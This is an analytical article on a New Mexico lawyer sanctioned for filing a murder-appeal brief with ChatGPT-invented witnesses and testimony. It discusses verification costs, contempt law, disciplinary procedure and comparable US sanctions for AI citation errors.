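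The same thing happened to 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in an older and much larger experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023). One of its business problems was designed so that GPT-4 would tend to give a persuasive wrong answer. The spreadsheet suggested a different answer from the one a careful reader would find in the interview notes. All the consultants had those notes, just as Aarons had the transcript, but only 60% to 70% of those who used AI got the problem right, compared with about 84% of those who worked without it.

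The closest evidence about legal work comes from an experiment with students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research product called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster and improved much of their work. But students who used o1-preview handed in more invented material than those who worked without AI, while those who used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, handed in about as much. The researchers counted errors in the finished work, so these were errors the students had failed to remove. Students in an experiment have less at stake than a lawyer who signs a brief, so they might check less carefully.

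None of these experiments fully explains why people don't check, but confidence in the AI may be part of the reason. For their survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own behavior, and it can't show whether confidence affects critical thinking or the reverse.

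Errors also get through simply because checking a mostly accurate text is dull and rarely turns anything up. Suppose, for illustration, that a brief has 200 record citations and seven are false, one for each name in *Sandoval*. Then 193 of the 200 checks will confirm what the brief says. A lawyer who checks five citations at random has an 84% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably feel reassured.

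### Comparing the names with the witness list

The official record of a trial normally includes an index or log of the people who testified. A lawyer can check the names in a brief against it in a few minutes.

No one has published the witness list from Sandoval's trial. The table is based on the justices' finding that four of the people did not exist and on the assumption that the other three testified, which is likely but unconfirmed.

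| Name in the brief | On the witness list? | What the comparison reveals | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer Michelle Amarillo | No | No such witness | Nothing |
| Officer Sanchez | No | No such witness, unless a real officer with this common surname testified | The full name, if there is a match |
| Manal Al-Jibury | No | No such witness, if the reader compares full names | Nothing |
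| Teresa Marquez | No | No such witness | Nothing |
| Danny Stanton | Yes (assumed) | No problem | Whether he said Sandoval threatened him |
| Linda Stanton | Yes (assumed) | No problem | Whether she described threats to her husband |
| Mariah Chavez | Yes (assumed) | No problem | Whether she described the shooter's clothing |

The comparison exposes all four invented people. It would expose the false testimony attributed to each of the other three only if that person never testified.

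Checking witnesses' names can miss an invented one. The brief gave no first name for Officer Sanchez, so a careless reader could match the name to somebody else. A search for "Al-Jibury" alone would return many references to the victim, which could make Manal Al-Jibury look real.

The remaining false testimony takes longer to find because the checker has to confirm that a witness did not say something. Searching Chavez's testimony for "white shirt" could miss a description if she said "a light top" or the transcription software transcribed her words incorrectly. To be sure she never described the shooter, someone has to read everything she said.

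In practice, though, the quick comparison would probably have saved the brief. A lawyer who finds that one witness in a summary does not exist has good reason to distrust the rest, including the parts about real people.

### How long a full check takes

Take the same illustrative brief with 200 record citations, and assume that a lawyer needs three minutes to find each passage, read it and compare it with the brief. All 200 would take ten hours. A lawyer with less time could check a random sample. If seven citations are false and the lawyer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false citation is

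P = 1 − C(193, n) / C(200, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Citations checked | Time | Chance of finding at least one false citation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 minutes | 16% |
| 20 | 1 hour | 53% |
| 50 | 2.5 hours | 87% |
| 100 | 5 hours | 99% |
| 200 | 10 hours | 100% |

Spending an afternoon checking a sample of the citations would very likely have shown that something was badly wrong, although finding every false one would have taken the full ten hours. The sample has to be random because invented material tends to cluster. A lawyer who checked only the first 50 citations might cover an accurate part of the brief and stop before the false part.

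The three-minute estimate could easily be too low. New Mexico courts often keep the official trial record as audio, and in those cases citations refer to a date and time. Finding and playing a passage takes longer than reading a page. At six minutes each, the 200 citations would take 20 hours.

Reading the full 234,000-word transcript of the five-day trial imagined earlier would take about 15 and a half hours at 250 words a minute. It would also show what the summary left out, such as an objection that the trial judge wrongly overruled, which a citation check would miss. A lawyer asks for a summary to avoid this reading, but checking the summary properly takes most of the time saved, so reading the whole transcript adds less work than it might seem.

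### Who noticed the errors

No published account establishes who first noticed the false testimony. NetForLawyers writes that the Supreme Court discovered it, and Cole writes that the judges caught Aarons, but neither explains how. Scarcella and Bot Mutiny do not say who noticed it. The earliest public sign of the discovery is the August 2026 order to show cause, which could have followed a justice's own reading, a law clerk's check of the record or a complaint from the state.

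The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Issues 26-27 Term* (2026), a July list of the questions in the coming term's cases, may narrow this down a little. It has the figures "60-45-20" beside *State v. Sandoval* and "30-30-6" beside a civil case. These look like the page counts of the three briefs in an ordinary appeal: the brief in chief, the other side's answer and a shorter reply. A reply could plausibly run to six pages, but six pages would be an odd limit for a court to set.

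If that reading is correct, the state had already filed a 45-page answer by July, and Aarons had filed a 20-page reply. The state's lawyers would then have worked through the brief in chief before the court's order. Either they missed the false testimony, or they reported it and the court acted later. Writing the reply would also have given Aarons another chance to check the facts. The justices later struck "all briefing", which fits a case with several briefs, but the figures in the list are not explained and may mean something else.

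The state's lawyers had the record and a professional interest in finding mistakes, but lawyers look hardest at statements that hurt their own side. The state had strong reason to check a description of the shooter that might not match Sandoval. It had much less reason to question Danny Stanton's supposed testimony that Sandoval had threatened him, because that helped the prosecution. Lawyers who handle appeals for the state often did not attend the trial either, so they too may know the witnesses only from documents.

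In other cases, opponents have found the AI errors. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer noticed that six cases in the other side's opening brief did not exist. Later filings from that side brought the total number of invented cases to 23.

An opponent can also find one error and leave the rest for the judge. According to Guam Courts' *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026), a defendant in a civil case objected that several decisions cited against her were irrelevant and one was fictitious. The court then examined the brief more closely and found mistakes in at least 13 of the 31 citations, including wrong statutes and wrong quotations. The lawyer said he had filed a preliminary version instead of the corrected one.

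Judges also miss false citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) concerns another murder appeal before a state supreme court. At oral argument, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor that the order refusing a new trial cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the point. He said the nonexistent cases had also been in her earlier brief. The judge's order had therefore repeated false citations from a brief, making readers more inclined to trust them, and they were not caught until the case reached a higher court. The prosecutor said the order she had submitted had since been revised.

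False testimony could spread the same way. If the justices in *Sandoval* had repeated Teresa Marquez's description of the shooter in an opinion, later readers could have cited the state's highest court for the account of a witness who didn't exist.

### Why outsiders rarely catch invented testimony

Court decisions are public and many are free online, so anyone can look up a precedent, including journalists, law students and rival lawyers. A search for an invented case takes less than a minute and finds nothing, and software can run the search automatically.

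Misdescribed precedents take more work to catch. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of AI errors in court filings, most often finds invented cases, invented quotations, and real cases that do not support the lawyer's argument, and he considers the last kind harder to spot (Michigan Public, 2025). The brief's accounts of *Lopez* and *Manus* are errors of this kind. To catch them, a reader has to read and understand both decisions, but these are available to everyone.

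Testimony is different because the evidence is in the record of one trial. The court and the lawyers on each side have copies. Other people may be able to request one, but they would need a reason to take the trouble and possibly pay for it. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Supreme Court of New Mexico Announces Its 2026-2027 Term* (2026) includes directions for finding the briefs in cases set for oral argument, but doesn't mention transcripts. A member of the public could therefore read about Officer Amarillo in such a brief and have no convenient way to find out that she did not exist. A local reporter who had sat through the whole trial might notice, but few trials have such a reporter.

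Sandoval, the client, was an obvious person to ask because he was at his own trial and would have known whether a Teresa Marquez testified. No published account says whether he saw the brief before Aarons filed it.

This difference probably distorts what is known about AI errors in court. The dozens of earlier penalties that Scarcella mentions were for errors about the law. Invented testimony may be rarer than those errors, since a lawyer usually has a transcript to give the model but may ask it for precedents without supplying any sources. Invented testimony is also much less likely to be discovered. The known cases can't show how much each explanation accounts for the pattern.

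### Criticism of lawyers who miss the other side's errors

In the year to mid-2026, some American courts also admonished lawyers for failing to identify and report fake citations in the other side's filings. In at least two cases, judges denied legal fees or other relief to lawyers who had not alerted them to AI errors. In a San Diego dispute over custody of a dog, one lawyer cited fake cases and the trial judge relied on them. The appeals court said that both sides had failed to verify the cases.

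There is a good argument for this. American courts depend on each side to test the other's claims, and a judge with hundreds of cases has less time for any one brief than the lawyer paid to answer it. An opponent who notices a fake case and keeps quiet, perhaps to expose it later, lets the court waste its time. If opponents check nothing, the judge is the only safeguard.

But it makes one client pay for another lawyer's carelessness. The ABA Journal describes a California case in which a defense lawyer asked for $23,000 in fees for the time spent finding errors in a prosecutor's filing. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, that would be more than 57 hours of work. The appeals court twice refused to impose sanctions, though it ordered a new bail hearing. A lawyer who expects to recover nothing has to decide how much of a client's money to spend looking for mistakes that may not be there, and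 a public defender has to take the time from other clients.

Checking testimony would burden opposing lawyers even more than checking precedents. Confirming that 30 precedents exist takes perhaps half an hour, while checking the record citations in a long brief may take ten hours or more. Requiring opposing lawyers to report false testimony they notice seems easy to defend, but requiring them to find all of it would make them repeat the other lawyer's work. It would also assume that they are more careful than the other lawyer, which is not always true. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed four lawyers from a case after both sides had filed briefs with AI-generated mistakes.

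## Why the court held the lawyer in contempt and what each penalty does

Regardless of what the state's lawyers might have caught, the justices blamed Aarons, who had signed the brief, for the false testimony. Scarcella reports that they held him in contempt for failing to verify it. According to Bot Mutiny, Aarons admitted that he had not even given his client, Sandoval, copies of the court papers. The justices concluded that he had shown "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client".

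Neither account mentions a specific rule of professional conduct. At the hearing, Justice Bacon referred to the code of conduct only in general terms. The rule numbers in the coverage come from commentators.

### Ignorance or a gamble

Aarons said he had not understood hallucinations. Cole quotes the reply at length, and NetForLawyers attributes it to Bacon. She said that lawyers' trouble with AI was in the news every day, and that her 13-year-old nephew and 75-year-old stepmother both knew about hallucinations. She told Aarons that he had either "buried [his] head in the sand", which she called an intentional choice to be uninformed, or that he "took a gamble". In her view, neither was consistent with the code.

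A careless person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, while a reckless person notices the risk and goes ahead anyway. Taking a gamble is reckless, because a person has to know about a risk to gamble on it. Burying one's head in the sand is closer to what lawyers call willful blindness, in which someone suspects an unwelcome fact and deliberately avoids confirming it.

Bacon's two options leave out a third possibility, that Aarons had heard that chatbots invent things but did not connect this to what he was doing. Most of the news was about lawyers who had relied on precedents that did not exist. A lawyer who had read it all could still have thought that a chatbot would not invent anything when given a transcript. Relying on that mistaken belief in a murder appeal would have been careless, but not a gamble. The belief would also explain why he expected a "bulletproof"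 summary.

But he told Reuters he had not understood the degree to which AI could hallucinate, which suggests he knew that it sometimes did. If so, he took some risk by filing the brief unchecked, though whether that was reckless depends on how large he thought the risk was. What Bacon's relatives knew cannot settle that, because it is good evidence of what a lawyer ought to know but weaker evidence of what this lawyer knew.

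Her argument establishes serious carelessness and makes recklessness plausible, but doesn't prove recklessness. Olaque quotes a simpler point from Justice Thomson, that confirming the facts is the lawyer's duty. This point is harder to rebut because it doesn't depend on what Aarons knew about AI. A lawyer also has to check a summary written by a paralegal.

### The apology and the finding about remorse

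The court's finding that Aarons lacked remorse is hard to reconcile with the hearing, where he blamed his own stupidity. He told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake, but that statement appeared two days after the written order, too late to influence the justices.

The justices probably found that Aarons lacked remorse partly because of how he had treated Sandoval. Aarons had not told Sandoval about the errors, and he had not mentioned ChatGPT to him or his family. Cole reports that Aarons told the justices his client was hard to reach. Prison does make calls and visits difficult, but a lawyer can still send a letter. The justices also cited the lack of remorse and the lack of concern for the client in the same sentence. However, published accounts do not explain how they reached the finding, and someone who watches the video might judge the apology differently.

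Calling this an "honest mistake" denies that Aarons meant to deceive anyone, but it doesn't rule out carelessness. No published account reports a finding that he intended to deceive.

### Three professional duties

NetForLawyers analyzes the case under two of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, 1.1 on competence and 3.3 on honesty toward the court. The model rules are binding only in states that adopt them, and New Mexico's versions are Rules 16-101 and 16-303. Rule 16-104, on communication with clients, also applies to what Aarons did, although NetForLawyers does not discuss it.

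Competence is the easiest of the three rules to apply. It requires a lawyer to bring the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the case needs, and a lawyer can break it without meaning to. The bar association's commentary adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, which is close to Bacon's point about the news. Even without that commentary, the duty to be thorough would be enough to show a violation, because Aarons admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the precedents in a brief for a man serving a life sentence.

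It is less clear whether Aarons violated the duty of candor. NetForLawyers describes Rule 16-303 of the New Mexico Rules of Professional Conduct as a strict ban on false statements to a court, but the rule applies only when a lawyer "knowingly" makes a false statement of fact or law, or knowingly fails to correct an important one made earlier. If Aarons believed the summary, he did not break the first part of the rule when he filed the brief. The second part would apply from the moment he learned that the testimony was false. Published accounts do not say when he learned this, and the justices already knew by the time of the order to show cause.

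Recklessness would probably not be enough either. Rule 16-802, in the same set of rules, bars lawyers from making false statements about a judge's integrity knowingly or "with reckless disregard" for whether they are true. Rule 16-303 does not mention recklessness, which suggests the omission was deliberate. So even if Bacon was right that Aarons took a gamble, Aarons may not have violated the candor rule. Someone could argue that a lawyer who knows he has checked nothing also knows that he cannot honestly vouch for the facts, but that stretches the rule's wording.

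Aarons's duty to keep his client informed depends least on what he knew about AI. Clients have a right to know about important developments in their cases, and Aarons was facing punishment over the main document in Sandoval's appeal. Sandoval needed to know this to decide whether to keep Aarons as his lawyer. Aarons knew about the errors by the hearing at the latest and still had not told him.

### Whether an unknowingly false brief is direct contempt

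A lawyer can face contempt and professional discipline independently of each other. *In re Maestas*, a 2022 decision of the New Mexico Court of Appeals reprinted in the State Bar of New Mexico's *Bar Bulletin* (2023), is a useful guide to contempt in the state. Alan Maestas was defending a truck driver accused of sexually abusing a 12-year-old girl. His expert witness was unavailable on the trial date, and the judge refused to postpone the trial again. Maestas came to court but declined to proceed because he believed he could not defend his client properly without the expert. The judge held him in direct contempt and eventually sentenced him to 182 days in jail, with 152 suspended, and a $999 fine.

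The Court of Appeals distinguished civil contempt, which pressures someone to obey an order, from criminal contempt, which punishes something already done. Aarons had to pay a fixed sum for a brief he had already filed, so his penalty looks like one for criminal contempt, though published accounts do not use that term.

Criminal contempt is direct only when the misconduct happens in open court and the judge sees every essential part of it. Otherwise, the contempt is indirect, and the accused is entitled to notice and a hearing. Maestas openly refused to obey in the courtroom, so his contempt was direct. The Court of Appeals contrasted him with two other New Mexico lawyers who had failed to appear in court. A judge can see that a lawyer is absent but not why, and one of the two had been due in another court at the same time.

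Judges can easily abuse the power to punish direct contempt on the spot. Legal Newsline's *New Mexico SC* reports that a state judge jailed 32 spectators after some of them disrupted a hearing. The New Mexico Supreme Court called this "an unlawful abuse of judicial power".

Filing a false brief is not clearly direct or indirect contempt. Aarons filed it with the justices, who could compare it with the trial record. But he had prepared it and failed to check it outside the court, and the justices learned how the false testimony got into it from his written response and his answers at the hearing. On a strict reading of *Maestas*, that sounds more like indirect contempt. The label may have made little practical difference, because Aarons received notice, a chance to respond in writing and a hearing before all five justices. He had also admitted the main facts.

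Criminal contempt in New Mexico requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but the *Maestas* opinion does not define the required state of mind. The Court of Appeals did reject good faith as a defense. Maestas sincerely believed he was protecting his client, but he could have obeyed the order and gone ahead with the trial. Only someone who cannot comply, through no fault of their own, has a defense. Aarons could not use that defense, since nothing published suggests that anything prevented him from reading the transcript.

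But Maestas knew he was defying a judge, while Aarons, by his own account, did not know the testimony he filed was false, and filing it unknowingly is not obviously disobedience. The contempt finding makes more sense if it rests on Aarons signing the brief, and so vouching for its facts, when he knew he had not checked them against the transcript. On that reading, it doesn't matter whether he suspected the facts were false, so the justices did not need to choose between Bacon's two explanations. Scarcella's description of the finding as contempt for failing to verify fits this reading.

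Federal judges can penalize lawyers more directly under Rule 11, which covers court filings. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a federal case in New Mexico in which the judge used the rule to penalize a lawyer for a brief with AI errors. The standard is whether the lawyer acted reasonably, so the judge did not have to find bad faith, and ignorance of the technology was no excuse.

### The $5,000 payment

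The $5,000 goes to the Client Protection Fund, which reimburses people whose lawyers have dishonestly taken their money. None of it goes to Sandoval, and the published lists of penalties do not include a refund of legal fees. If the 30 days ran from the date of the written order, the payment was due on October 9, 2026.

Aarons's payment is high for New Mexico. In *Maestas*, the Court of Appeals reviewed earlier contempt penalties against lawyers to decide whether a jail sentence was excessive. The table lists the fines the court described, along with Aarons's payment.

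| Year | What the lawyer did | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Failed to follow the rules for appeals | $250 |
| 1983 | Broke rules on lawyers not licensed in the state (two lawyers) | $250 each |
| 1985 | Failed to share evidence as the rules required (two prosecutors) | $100 each |
| 1985 | Became combative and belligerent | $10,000, which the appeals court found excessive without a jury trial |
| 1992 | Refused to take off a bandana and put on a tie in court | $50 |
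| 1993 | Violated orders to share evidence | $500 |
| 1995 | Ignored the 1993 disciplinary order | $1,540, at $10 a day |
| 2002 | Kept interrupting and arguing with a judge | $1,000 |
| 2026 | Filed a brief with invented testimony (Aarons) | $5,000 |

The two oldest fines and the $100 penalties suggest that contempt in New Mexico can cover breaches of procedural rules as well as open defiance. This supports the case against Aarons, although these short descriptions do not show whether those lawyers broke the rules on purpose.

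Aarons's penalty may have been too large to impose without offering him a jury trial. In the case with the $10,000 fine, the Court of Appeals told the trial judge to reduce the fine to $1,000 or hold a jury trial, because a larger contempt fine gives the accused person a right to a jury. Aarons's payment is five times that limit, and no published account mentions a jury or a waiver of one. The justices may have treated the money as a professional sanction, which they could impose under their general authority over lawyers, rather than as a criminal fine. Sending it to a fund for wronged clients fits that explanation. The Court of Appeals still cited the $1,000 limit in 2022, although $1,000 in 1973, when the state Supreme Court applied the limit, would be worth more than $7,000 today. No higher state court could have heard an objection from Aarons.

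New Mexico judges choosing a contempt penalty must weigh how serious the consequences were, the public's interest in ending the defiance, and the need to deter future defiance. They should also use no more power than necessary. The Court of Appeals upheld Maestas's conviction but rejected his sentence on this ground. *In re Maestas* (Duffy, 2025) records that he later challenged the contempt order again, then did not oppose the court's proposal to affirm it.

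By this standard, $5,000 seems defensible. The harm was serious, because a man serving life had to start his appeal again with new briefs. There was also a need for deterrence, since dozens of earlier penalties around the country had not stopped lawyers from filing unchecked AI text. The fine alone may even be too small to deter anyone. Reading the transcript of a five-day trial would take fifteen and a half hours, worth $6,200 at $400 an hour. A lawyer on a fixed fee could therefore save more by skipping the transcript than the fine would cost, and invented testimony is unlikely to be noticed. The publicity and the threat to a lawyer's license are probably stronger deterrents.

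The order is unpublished and sets no precedent, so a trial judge who finds invented testimony in another brief does not have to treat the filing as direct contempt or start from $5,000. An unrelated order from the same court, *Baca v. Richards* (Vigil, 2025), carries the standard notice that Rule 12-405 restricts how lawyers can cite unpublished decisions. A published opinion could have settled whether filing a brief without knowing it is false is direct contempt, and whether the $1,000 limit applies.

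### Removal from the case and from the court

Replacing Aarons with the Law Office of the Public Defender protected Sandoval more than it punished Aarons. A defendant has a right to a lawyer in a first appeal, and the justices had just found that Aarons lacked concern for his client. The appointment does not decide whether the conviction should stand.

According to Bot Mutiny, the ban on appearing before the Supreme Court applies only to that court, so Aarons can still represent clients in New Mexico's trial courts and its Court of Appeals. It still limits a criminal defense lawyer's work, because appeals from life sentences go straight to the Supreme Court. The justices can impose the ban because they have general control over the profession. The preamble to New Mexico's professional rules, available on NMOneSource, the state's official legal website, places ultimate authority over lawyers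 largely in the courts.

Aarons is barred from the state's highest court until the outcome of "any" disciplinary proceedings, so the bar has no fixed end date. A dismissal within weeks would presumably end it, but a contested case could keep it in place for months, even if the Disciplinary Board eventually gives him the mildest penalty available.

### What the Disciplinary Board can do

The September order referred Aarons to the Disciplinary Board, a step that only begins an investigation. The order did not disbar him or suspend his license.

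The Board's disciplinary counsel, who investigates and prosecutes, handles the first stage. Under Rule 17-105 of the New Mexico Rules Governing Discipline, counsel can end the investigation with a dismissal, a letter of caution, an informal admonition or formal charges. A reviewing officer must approve any informal admonition, and any dismissal of a complaint that has reached formal investigation.

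If counsel files charges, the Board's chair assigns them to a hearing officer or committee, and the lawyer can file an answer. Under *Rule 17-309*, any alleged fact that the lawyer does not specifically deny counts as admitted, and a lawyer who files no answer can argue only about the discipline. Aarons has already admitted the main facts to the Supreme Court, so a hearing would probably concentrate on his state of mind, his treatment of Sandoval and the appropriate penalty. He could also try to settle the charges under *Rule 17-211*, which lets a lawyer offer a sworn conditional admission before the committee has held its hearing and issued its findings.

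Under *Rule 17-104*, the officer or committee sends findings and a recommendation to the Board after a hearing. The Board can impose the milder penalties itself, but for the others its chair sends a recommendation to the Supreme Court. The table lists the possible results of an investigation and the penalties in *Rule 17-206*, from mildest to most severe.

| Result | Who decides | Effect on the lawyer's right to practice |
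|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Disciplinary counsel, with a reviewing officer's agreement | None |
| Letter of caution | Disciplinary counsel | None |
| Informal admonition | Disciplinary counsel with approval, or the Board | None |
| Formal reprimand | The Board | None |
| Public censure | Supreme Court | None, but the criticism is public |
| Suspension for a fixed time | Supreme Court | Ends automatically |
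| Indefinite suspension | Supreme Court | The lawyer must apply to return |
| Disbarment | Supreme Court | The lawyer loses the license |

A serious penalty would therefore come from the same court that has already found that Aarons lacked remorse. Aarons could still contest it, as the lawyer did in *In the Matter of Robert Richards* (1997). He asked the New Mexico Supreme Court for a hearing and argued that the evidence against him was insufficient, but the justices accepted the Board's recommendation and publicly censured him for knowingly making a false statement in an appeal brief to deceive the court.

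That case suggests disbarment is unlikely here, since Richards lied on purpose and kept his license. Notes to *Rule 16-304* of the New Mexico Rules of Professional Conduct describe a similar result from 1984, when a lawyer received a public censure and a $1,000 fine for knowingly making false statements in a brief. The same notes mention an indefinite suspension for incompetence and an untrue statement to a court, but that lawyer had also charged an excessive fee and broken several other rules.

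If the Board accepts that Aarons did not know the testimony was false, he acted less dishonestly than either of the two censured lawyers. But the harm may have been greater, since the false statements involved seven named people and two precedents, and his client is serving a life sentence. A reprimand, a public censure or a short suspension all seem possible. His failure to tell Sandoval could increase the penalty, because it continued after he knew what had gone wrong and he cannot blame it on ChatGPT.

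## How other US courts have punished lawyers for AI errors

Aarons's $5,000 fine is more than most American lawyers have paid when courts ordered them to pay for AI errors, but far less than the largest amounts. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the entries in Damien Charlotin's public database of AI hallucination cases on October 12, 2026, and found 587 American cases that involved a lawyer. Of these, 158 had a dollar figure. The median was $3,000, and 69 were for $5,000 or more. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Some of these amounts are fines and others are orders to pay the other side's legal fees, so the comparison is rough.

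Courts have fined some lawyers, only warned others, and barred others from practicing before them for months. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that two lawyers had acted in bad faith.

### Lawyers who admitted their errors

New Mexico's federal district court imposed one of the lighter penalties in *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025). The government had removed Azadeh Dehghani, an immigration detainee, from the country while her legal challenge was pending, and her lawyer, Felipe Millan, had to explain why the court could still hear the case. He was short of time, so he bought a brief from a freelance lawyer for $750, made minimal changes and signed it without reading the cases it cited. At least six of those cases did not exist, and the magistrate judge concluded that ChatGPT or a similar program had probably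 invented them.

Millan admitted what he had done, apologized and filed a corrected brief. He also told the court about errors the government's lawyers had not identified. The magistrate judge announced a $2,000 fine at the hearing, then reduced it to $1,500, twice the price of the brief. The judge also ordered Millan to take a one-hour course and report himself to the state bars of New Mexico and Texas. Millan objected only to reporting himself. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research*, a district judge upheld that requirement.

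Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such rulings, lists a similar one from the same court in September 2025. A lawyer suing Albuquerque's public schools admitted that she had not verified AI-generated citations. She had failed to do the necessary review at least three times, and the court imposed $3,000 in sanctions.

In Alabama, three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow made much the same mistake as Millan, but the judge treated them more harshly. They were defending a former state prisons commissioner against an inmate who said he had not been protected from repeated stabbings. Two of their motions contained five false citations from ChatGPT. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that a partner admitted using the program, which violated the firm's policy, and that the firm apologized.

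In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. She also made them give her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She thought inventing legal authority called for far more than "the reprimands and modest fines that have become common". She did not penalize the firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misconduct.

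In Mississippi, both sides of one case filed invented citations. The law firm Steptoe identifies the case as *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute between a lawyer and a city over fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI without checking the results and a local lawyer who signed the brief without reviewing it. All four admitted their part. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from the district for two years. She ordered the out-of-state lawyers to pay $3,500 and $2,500 and the local lawyers to pay $1,000 each, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. Aycock blamed blind reliance on technology and said the case showed the risk of acting as a rubber stamp for another lawyer.

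### False explanations and repeated errors

In an opening brief for a family seeking protection from deportation, California immigration lawyer Mike Singh Sethi cited two nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to two real ones. William Rounds, another California immigration lawyer on the case, noticed the nonexistent cases while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then told the court that they were typographical errors and offered two real cases with similar names, but neither supported his points. At the argument, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded within minutes that it was possible. An unlicensed law graduate had written the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

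In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practice before the court for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used to prepare a filing. The judges wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, whether the errors come from a program or a person. They were not punishing the use of AI. They said the penalties were severe because of the repeated lack of candor, and that an early admission and apology might have led to lighter ones.

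That decision also bears on whether Aarons broke the candor rule, which applies only to a lawyer who "knowingly" makes a false statement. The judges relied on the circumstances, including Sethi and Rounds's practice of not reading the cases, to infer what the two knew. The judges also suggested in a footnote that using a tool known to be unreliable without checking its output could fall under California's ban on knowingly misquoting an authority. If New Mexico's Disciplinary Board took the same view, Aarons's trust in his summary would be a weaker defense.

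The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the decisions of immigration judges, soon extended Sethi's suspension to its own cases, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security (*Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, 2026). Under the board's regulations, a suspension by a federal court normally leads to a matching one. Sethi argued that a duty to verify his filings would protect the public well enough, that he had not clearly misled the court on purpose, and that his clients would suffer. The board rejected these arguments and found the claims about his clients vague and speculative. The suspension runs for six months from June 13, 2026, the same period as the original one, but it covers much more of an immigration lawyer's work.

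Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred the lawyer to the Bar. The case is probably *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), in which the judges described the many opinions, courses and news reports about the problem and found it hard to believe that a lawyer could be unaware of it. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a legal blog, appears to describe the same decision.

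According to that account, the lawyer, who had a forty-year career, did not respond for more than a month. He then said he had not fully appreciated that AI could produce false citations, an explanation very similar to Aarons's. He called AI a supplemental research tool, but the judges concluded it was probably his main or only one. They fined him $1,500, ordered him to pay the other side's fees for answering the defective brief, and referred him to the Florida Bar.

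Steven Feldman, a solo lawyer in New York, submitted filings with nonexistent cases or false quotations three times while defending a company in the trademark suit *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. Judge Katherine Polk Failla responded with a default judgment in February 2026, so the company lost without a decision on the merits. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) quotes her as writing that Feldman "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that she had no objection to using AI for research and writing, but felt she had to act against a lawyer who kept failing to verify his work.

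In October 2026 the judge also ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that Feldman had given them "the runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

### What separates light from heavy penalties

| Case | Errors | Response | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
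| *Dehghani* | At least 6 invented cases | Admission and apology | $1,500 | Course, self-report to two state bars |
| Butler Snow | 5 false citations in two motions | Admission and apology | None reported | Removal, public reprimand, bar referral |
| *Withers* | Invented citations on both sides | Admission by all four lawyers | $1,000 to $3,500 each | Removal of all four; two-year ban for two |
| *LNU* and *Sethi* | 2 invented cases, plus false quotations and misdescribed cases | Denial, then partial admission | $2,500 each | Six-month suspensions |
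| Florida appeal | At least 46 hallucinations | Over a month of silence, then a plea of ignorance | $1,500 plus the other side's fees | Bar referral |
| *Flycatcher* | False citations in three filings | Further false citations | Nearly $39,000 in fees | Default judgment against the client |
| *Sandoval* | 4 invented witnesses, false testimony from 3 other people, 2 misdescribed precedents | Admission, but the court found no remorse | $5,000 | Removal, ban from the court until any disciplinary case ends, referral to the Disciplinary Board |

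The number of errors explains very little of the difference in fines. The Florida lawyer's fine was the same as Millan's, although his filings had at least seven times as many hallucinations. Earlier fines reviewed in *Dehghani* also show no clear relationship. One lawyer paid $1,500 for a single invented case, and two others paid $2,000 and $2,500 for two cases each. A lawyer who drafted a document with eight paid $3,000, while a lawyer in Indiana paid $15,000 for three. The Indiana judge imposed $5,000 for each brief that contained false citations.

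Repetition across filings seems to matter more. Feldman's third faulty filing caused his client to lose the lawsuit. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case over false citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The lawyer in the New York foreclosure appeal with 23 invented cases had to pay $5,000, the same amount as Aarons. He had called the first invented cases citation or formatting errors and then filed more, according to the New York State Bar Association.

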